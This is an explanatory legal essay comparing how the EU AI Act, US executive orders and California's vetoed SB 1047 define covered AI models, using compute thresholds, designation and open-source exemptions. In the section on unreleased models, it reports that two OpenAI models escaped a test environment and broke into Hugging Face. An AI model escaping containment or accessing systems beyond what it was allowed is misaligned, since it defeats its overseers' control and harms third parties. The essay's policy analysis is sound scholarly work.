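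Many developers keep their training compute secret. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. For the legal publisher, this lowers the limit from 5 trillion tokens to 1.4 trillion. The limit falls more sharply for a smaller model. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23, about seven times the fallback figure. Modifiers of small models therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

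A modifier who does become a provider mostly has to document only what it changed. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

The rule may leave a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 more. The cumulative total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the first company never released a model above the threshold. Compute is also a poor guide to the effect of removing a model's safety training, which takes very little computation and could greatly increase the risk. The Commission could address either case by applying its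 general test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

### What "systemic risk" means

The stricter category depends on several linked definitions. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

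Article 3(64) compares a model with its competitors, and the European Commission confirms that it does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 can therefore drop out of the definition as better ones appear, even though it is as dangerous as before. The compute presumption, by contrast, uses a fixed threshold, so it covers more models each year unless the Commission raises the threshold.

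Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as having systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also present a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). In the Commission's reading, a model is classified if it meets either condition in Article 51, and a provider who thinks it harmless has to prove it. The text of Article 51 supports the Commission, because it classifies a model that meets "any" of its conditions. But Article 52 lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold presents no systemic risk, which would make little sense if capabilities alone were enough.

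### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification. The European Commission accepts evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and puts the burden of proof on the provider. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. A provider whose mediocre model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case when the largest training runs exceed 10^26, but a much weaker one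 if the model had used 8 × 10^25.

Safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk category. If a model could assist with a cyberattack but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission regards the risk as present and the refusals as one way of managing it. This seems right for a rule that decides which models are covered, because otherwise a company could leave the category by pointing to precautions that nobody would then have the power to check.

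The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties stop from that point. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

### Designation below the line

Designation lets the Act cover a dangerous model that needed little compute. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, and it must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. Springlex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces these criteria. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which can be estimated from cost, training time or energy use. The later criteria cover the kinds of input and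 output, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

The annex does not say how much each criterion counts or what level is enough, so a developer whose model is below 10^25 cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it. However, the developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider hides a model above the threshold, its duties still run from the day the model qualified, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify.

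### The open-source exemption

A provider is exempt from some obligations if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters and basic information about its design and use. It does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and if it is based outside the Union, it does not need a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because a model's parameters don't reveal what data it was trained on. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

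Many models that people call open do not qualify. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3, a widely used open-weight model, required such an agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The provider also can't make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support, but it may not offer the model only on a website with advertisements or collect personal data from those who download it, except for security purposes.

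The guidelines allow no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the author and share under similar terms, but a few paragraphs later they also accept proportionate terms against uses that threaten public safety or fundamental rights. A developer who wants to forbid the use of its model for weapons can probably rely on the second passage, since it deals with that case specifically.

### Models that never leave the company

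In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

The Act may not have required more. A Chinese legal essay, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that the Act's definitions exclude unreleased models. Article 3(63) excepts models in research and development, a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means supplying it to others for the first time. If a company never intends to release a model, it is hard to say when the duties to test it and report incidents would start.

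The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap in two ways. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through all later development by the same company. If OpenAI tests an early version and sells a later one, the duty to assess and reduce risks also covers the testing. The guidelines also count internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it only to decide on loans would be covered. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to maintain the software behind its public chatbot would arguably be covered too.

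A model that only runs experiments to help build the next model would probably remain outside the Act, at least until some version of it reached customers. The Commission's reading also stretches the Act's wording, which refers to *supplying* a model "for distribution or use on the Union market", so a company could contest it in court. The Act's uncertain coverage of unreleased models is a serious weakness in a law concerned with models that might escape their developer's control, because a model can escape before anyone has sold it.

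### The first months of enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

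It soon used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). 虎嗅网 reports that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission did not publish the full list. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

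The additional questions suggest that the AI Office had a working idea of which models carry systemic risk. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it remains uncertain which providers have notified the Commission of a model, whether any has persuaded it that a notified model does not carry systemic risk, and whether the Commission has designated a model below the compute threshold.

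The training-data summaries roughly indicate which companies accept that they are general-purpose providers. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, even though reports had compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the larger American models. A missing summary might mean that a company disputes the definition, has an older model with time left to comply, or is ignoring the law.

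The tests seem stable so far. In May 2026 the European Commission's web page for the guidelines still had only the July 2025 version, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August, gives the systemic-risk threshold as 10^25. The Commission can change that number without a new law.

### Too wide or too narrow?

Critics can argue that the category is too wide because a small company or a university spin-off can afford to reach it. At the price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, and prices per operation have tended to fall. Defenders can reply that the duties at this level are modest and consist mostly of paperwork, some of which open-source developers can skip. That reply is fair for a company with a lawyer but weaker for a team of five people who must first work out whether their model performs tasks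 "competently".

The stricter category has a similar problem. The Act aims at models as capable as the most advanced ones, but probably not all of the roughly eighteen models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 FLOP in May 2026 were that capable. Providers of the weaker models can try to rebut the presumption, but they must meet the safety duties in the meantime. On the other hand, a model doesn't become safer when a more capable one is released. If the concern is help with weapons or cyberattacks, a threshold that keeps last year's best models in scope arguably serves the Act's purpose better than the Act's own relative definition does.

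The opposite complaint is that compute and language are the wrong criteria. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model that could help researchers develop medicines and, conceivably, help someone else develop toxins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model because it is at the forefront of its field and has an unusual type of input and output, factors the Commission must consider under Annex XIII.

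Designation answers the objection about compute, but the Commission can designate only a *general-purpose* model. ESM3 produces proteins, not language, so it fails the indicative criterion, and it looks similar to the weather model that the guidelines exclude. Supporters of designation would have to show that designing many kinds of protein amounts to "a wide range of distinct tasks". One good argument for them is that Annex XIII of the Act gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that can count towards designation. Legislators may have been thinking only of language models that also handle genetic data, but the example makes more sense if they thought a specialised biological model could qualify.

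## United States executive orders: "dual-use foundation model"

Unlike the EU's compute threshold, which is in a statute, the American one came from an executive order and lasted less than fifteen months. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can put duties on private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence.

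"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The order applied it to AI models and gave two definitions of "dual-use foundation model", one that described the models that worried the government and another that determined which companies had to report.

### The description

The descriptive definition in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had five conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

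In late 2023 the leading language models probably met the first four conditions. The fifth was much harder to judge. The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks (helping non-experts make weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evading human control) but introduced them with "such as", so an evaluator could add others. It also didn't specify how well a model had to perform at these tasks.

Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still met it, even if the model was trained to refuse. The European Commission later took the same position on safeguards. The phrase about easy modification mattered most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The order also did not say how much work a modification could take and still count as easy.

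The parameter count was the only condition an engineer could check, although "tens of billions" might start at 10 billion or at 20. It excluded every small model, however dangerous. The drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of toxic molecules would have been excluded because it was too small, as well as because its training data was too narrow. Distillation makes this exclusion harder to defend, because the definition would not have covered an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a much larger one, even if it had an alarming score on a weapons test.

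### The reporting test

Few companies could have said with confidence whether the description covered their own models. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting, and set numerical thresholds to apply until it did.

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold | Who had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | The developer |
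| Training a model on "primarily biological sequence data" | More than 10^23 operations | The developer |
| Having a large computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquired, developed or possessed it |
| A foreign customer training a model on an American cloud service | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size above | The cloud company, once Commerce had issued regulations |

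Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* likens the description to a statute and the numbers to the detailed regulation an agency writes under it. Only the numbers determined what had to be reported. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that was excellent at breaking into computers would have fitted the description, but its developer would have had nothing to report. A video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations had to be reported even if it posed no security risk. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

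The order still used the description elsewhere. It directed NIST, the government's standards institute, to focus its red-teaming guidance on models that fit the description, and it directed the Commerce Department to study those with open weights. In July 2024, the department recommended monitoring these open-weight models but did not recommend restricting them.

The reporting test did not use the parameter count, and adding it would hardly have changed the results for general models. A model with 9 billion parameters would have needed about 1,900 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 operations, over a hundred times as many as the 15 trillion in the earlier example.

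The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. It gave no other instructions for counting, so it was unclear whether a company had to include fine-tuning, failed runs or the computation used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission later settled the same questions in several pages of guidelines.

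### Clusters, and a threshold above every known model

The cluster test concerned speed, while the model test concerned a total. The two fit together neatly:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model in under two weeks at full theoretical speed. The test let the government learn of such a cluster before its owner started a training run. Meeting the threshold would have taken about 320,000 A100 chips.

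The order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was ambiguous because the order didn't name a number format. In September 2024 xAI announced that it had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster's total was 9.9 × 10^19, just below the threshold. The same chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which puts the cluster at about twice the threshold. The order referred to the "theoretical maximum", which favours the higher figure. It also counted only machines in one data centre, so a company that split its chips between two sites could have stayed below the threshold at both.

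No known model had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, probably the largest model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Setting the threshold this high was sensible if the aim was to monitor the next generation of models and leave existing products alone. It also meant that the government would first learn about most reportable models while developers were still planning them.

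### Why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower

The order doesn't explain the figure of 10^23, but a possible reason is that developers had trained biological models with far less computation than language models. Biological models learn from strings of letters that represent DNA or the building blocks of proteins. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's protein model ESM-2 took about 7 × 10^22 operations to train, slightly below the threshold, and that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese model, took about 6 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded all biological models for years.

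A model trained only on proteins is plausibly also more dangerous per training operation. It may become useful for designing a toxin long before a general model of the same size would, because a language model spends most of its training on things like grammar, history and computer code. However, 10^23 operations are cheap enough that the lower threshold could cover university laboratories that had never dealt with a national security regulator.

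ESM3, the protein model whose status under the EU Act is uncertain, took about ten times as much computation to train as the special American threshold for biological models. It would presumably have been reportable in the United States, even though a model trained on proteins is hard to describe as "trained on broad data". The special threshold could therefore cover a model that did not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

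The word "primarily" was the weak point in the definition, because the mix of training data determined which threshold applied. A model trained with 10^24 operations on 60% DNA and 40% ordinary text would have been ten times above the 10^23 threshold for biological models. If the data had been 40% DNA and 60% text, the 10^26 threshold would have applied instead, and the model would have been a hundred times below it, though it might have learned nearly as much biology.

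### From the order to Commerce's rules

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed permanent conditions to replace the interim ones. Companies would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they were using more than 10^26 operations to train a model or planned to within six months. BIS kept the cluster speed threshold at 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet the conditions.

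The proposed rule had no separate threshold for biological models. The interim thresholds applied only until Commerce set its own, so the lower one for biological models would apparently have lapsed if BIS had finalised the rule, which it never did.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS also used the 10^26 threshold in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also put model weights under export control for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Customers abroad could still use such a model over the internet, because doing so doesn't transfer the weights.

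Open-weight models were exempt. American export law generally does not restrict published information, and a licence makes little sense for a file that anyone can download. The exemption had the odd result that a developer needed permission to send its weights to one partner in, say, Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide.

BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the scope of the rule depended on what competitors released. If Meta or a Chinese company had published a stronger model, some closed American models could have immediately dropped out of the controls. The exemption has some logic, because an adversary gains little by stealing a model worse than one it can get for free. But it meant that the rule protected a lead over open models rather than limiting any fixed level of danger.

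### Revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation ended the reporting duty and both definitions. *Legal Considerations* had noted that an agency or president can update a definition much more easily than Congress can, but that a statute is harder to undo.

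The export rule rested on separate legislation, so it remained formally in effect after the order ended, although companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Formally rescinding the rule requires a further notice in the Federal Register, but the controls on model weights were never applied in practice.

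That left no federal rule in operation that tied a duty to training compute. By then, xAI had released Grok 3 (February 2025), which Epoch AI estimates was trained with well over the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold remains mainly in state law, especially California's SB 53.

### Orders that define AI loosely or not at all

Trump's orders have set their scope differently. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. It defined AI only by reference to an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This wording is close to the OECD's 2019 definition and lacks the OECD's later revisions. The definition's breadth mattered little because the order gave instructions to agencies and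 put no duties on developers.

A July 2025 order concerns government purchasing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as stopping federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The order applies to companies that sell large language models to agencies, and it defines these models by their ability to answer prompts in natural language. A pure image generator seems to fall outside this definition, even though the preamble cites as a problem a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images.

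In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that targets state AI laws rather than AI models. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

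The order doesn't define "state AI law." The phrase could cover a safety law for the largest models, a ban on biased hiring software or a rule about faked videos of politicians. An official chooses which laws to target by judging how burdensome they are. The order does single out laws that would require models to alter truthful outputs, and it calls for a federal bill that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety.

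Loose wording matters less in this order than it would in a regulation of companies, because the order cannot cancel any state law by itself. Only Congress or a court can. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). State legislators can learn little from the order's text about whether a new bill will attract a similar challenge.

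### "Covered frontier model" and the unpublished framework

In June 2026, the federal government again addressed the most capable models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates the category "covered frontier model" and leaves the threshold to a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order sets no compute threshold, parameter count or revenue test.

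Testing capability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a small model that is good at hacking can qualify. But Trump's order tests only hacking ability, while Biden's description also covered models that could help with biological weapons or evade human control. A model that was dangerous in either of those ways but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under Trump's order.

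A developer also cannot tell whether its own model is covered, because the benchmark is secret. It has to ask the government, which the order allows while a model is still in development. Secrecy has a plausible justification, as a published test would reveal which attacks worry the NSA and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. A criminal or civil penalty based on a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's objection to laws whose meaning people must guess at. This scheme avoids the problem by being voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

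Under the scheme, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials set narrow criteria.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its scope from press reports and a source familiar with the government's briefing. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. The source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms.

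Leaving out open-weight models is a large exclusion, and the order's text doesn't require it. It may follow from the procedure, because a period of early access for selected partners suits a product that its developer controls, and a developer cannot take back published weights. As Nolan points out, the exclusion appears to remove the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review in any case.

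American open-weight companies are unsure whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were at the August meeting. In mid-October the text of the rules was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, included which models they cover in a list of unanswered questions.

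The words "de facto" in Conner's title reflect doubt about how voluntary the arrangement is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that declines the review, or whose model falls outside the category, can't assume the government won't intervene.

Testing also takes place under separate agreements, which need no definition of a frontier model because they bind whoever signs them. NIST (2026) announced an expanded set of these agreements in May. Under them, developers often supply versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do.

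### A new name for the same definition

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gives the new term the statute's existing definition of AI. A program that forecasts a warehouse's stock now counts as "super intelligence" if it counted as AI before. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

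The same order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Federal orders under both presidents have borrowed the statutory definition, so changing it could alter the reach of any later order that borrows it.

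## California's vetoed bill of 2024: "covered model"

While Biden's order was still in force, California's legislature passed a bill that required more than reporting. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Legislators had rewritten its central category, "covered model", several times in the seven months before the veto.

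### From "or" to "and"

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) used the federal threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model above that threshold, and any model that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability". With these additions, the bill would still apply if better training methods one day let a developer get the same performance from 2 × 10^25 operations.

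The bill's first draft referred to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", which could mean that it covered only that year's models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the phrase had stayed in by mistake. The version that the state Senate passed in May moved "in 2024" to the performance test, which covered a model if its training compute was large enough that it should match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This tied the standard to a fixed year, so it would not have risen as the best models improved. But nobody was known to have trained such a model yet, so a developer would have had to compare its own unfinished model with a hypothetical one.

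In June, Wiener dropped the performance test and added a minimum cost.

| Version | A new model was covered if it had | A fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Always counted as a "derivative" of the original |
| May | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 2024 model of that size | Same |
| Early June | More than 10^26 operations **and** a training cost above $100 million | Stopped being a derivative above 25% of the original's compute |
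| Late June | Same | Became a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August (final) | Same | Became a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations **and** a cost above $10 million |

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the two versions guarded against opposite errors. The performance test could only add models, which guarded against covering too few as training became more efficient, while the cost test could only remove them, which guarded against covering too many as computing became cheaper.

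### The cost floor

The $100 million floor was mainly meant to assure small companies that the bill would not cover them. In ten years, a start-up might be able to afford 10^26 operations, but a company that spends $100 million on a single training run is not small by most standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cited the floor as its first reason for calling the bill's requirements "not onerous".

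The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) priced training at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Salaries, data and what the developer actually paid for computing didn't count, so a company with its own chips or a large discount still had to use the market rate. The maximum fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the computing cost, calculated the same way.

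The bill didn't specify which chips to price, and in 2024 that could decide the result. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on older A100 chips. *Legal Considerations* assumed that 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so that the floor changed nothing at first. On Clark's lower figure it had already raised the threshold:

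$100 million ÷ $70 million × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

If compute prices had then halved, a model would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to be covered. At $10 million per 10^26 operations, it would have needed 10^27. The $100 million cost floor would also have risen with consumer prices from 2026, raising the compute needed slightly further.

The bill calculated a model's training cost from prices at the start of training, so a covered model would have stayed covered even if prices later fell. But a developer that repeated the same training run at lower prices could have avoided coverage. Suppose a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations cost $110 million in January 2025 and $80 million a year later. A developer that started in 2025 would have had every duty in the bill, and one that repeated the run in 2026 would have had none, although the two models would be equally capable.

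Supporters of the bill disliked this. thezvi complained that the law would now weaken over time instead of growing stronger, but conceded that the practical harm might be small, since the biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million and someone would already have trained a larger model. Safety tests on the larger model might reveal a danger, but the developer of the cheaper model would still have had no duty to act on it. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts.

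### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Early drafts made the original developer responsible for preventing harm from derivatives, however much another company had changed them. A firm that published its weights could have been held responsible for what was effectively another company's model. The 25% rule of early June set a limit, but a company could apply it only if it knew how much compute the original had used. The fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations removed that problem, but the EU's one-third rule still has it.

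Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

At $70 million per 10^26 operations, training this model costs $168 million, so it is a covered model. If a hospital-software company downloads the weights and trains the model further, how the bill classifies the new version depends on the amount of additional training.

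| Extra training | Operations | Cost | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10^23 | $210,000 | The original developer |
| 3 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | $12.6 million | The original developer |
| 6 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | $25.2 million | The software company, for the new model |

In the first two cases, the software company has no duties, and the original developer must take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "covered model derivative" causes or materially enables a critical harm. In the third case, the software company becomes a "developer" and needs its own safety plan and auditor, while the original developer keeps its duties for the model it released.

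The first case is by far the most realistic, and it exposes what looks like a drafting error. The final bill defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of *more than* $10 million. Under a literal reading, a $210,000 modification produces neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. If the company then builds the model into its hospital software, the result might count as a derivative under another clause, which covers copies "combined with other software". The gap would probably not have freed the original developer from having to address such modifications, because its safety plan had to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

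The original developer would therefore have had to anticipate what others might do with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, and the Assembly committee doubted that anyone could. A tiny fraction of that computation could be enough to make a safe model unsafe. GPT-4 had reportedly learned from about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour.

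### The objections and the amendments

Open-source developers objected most to the shutdown requirement. In an open letter quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the AI Alliance, an industry group, pointed out that a developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. It also complained that the performance test relied on "undefined benchmarks". The June amendments had already addressed both points by deleting the performance test and limiting the shutdown duty for derivatives to those the developer controlled.

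The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out a circular requirement in another part of the draft. A developer could exempt a covered model by showing that it lacked hazardous capabilities, but had to decide this before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption, which resolved the complaint but also meant that large models no more capable than ones known to be harmless could no longer be exempted. After that, a model above 10^26 operations was excluded only if it fell below the cost floor.

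The committee also closed a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most duties even if the original model's developer had made them, so a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and called the copy a derivative.

The August amendments were meant to help companies that build on open models. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explains the new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Only a company's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, not any done before the model's release. Several companies could in theory have split a large run to stay below the threshold, but Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to prevent that.

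These changes gave start-ups most of what they had asked for, at least on scope. They did much less for a company such as Meta that publishes the weights of very large models. It would no longer have to shut down other people's copies, but before release it would still have to judge whether others could modify the model to cause catastrophic harm. Some opponents also thought any compute threshold was a mistake. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wrote to Wiener that the bill's thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, argued that the bill's treatment of large models and their derivatives would entrench the biggest companies.

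### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the category of "covered model". He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

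According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. The two criticisms need separate answers, but they are compatible, because a badly placed threshold can miss dangerous models and also cover harmless ones.

Newsom was right about small models. The bill would not have come close to covering the drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, or the protein model ESM3. The deleted performance test would not have covered them either, because it measured *general* performance. Biden's order had a lower threshold for biological models, but California's drafters copied the order's main threshold without including the lower one. But this is an argument for adding a second category to the bill. The veto changed nothing for small models and blocked the proposed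 duties for large ones. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already attempting the harms in question, and that the issue was whether large models would make them easier.

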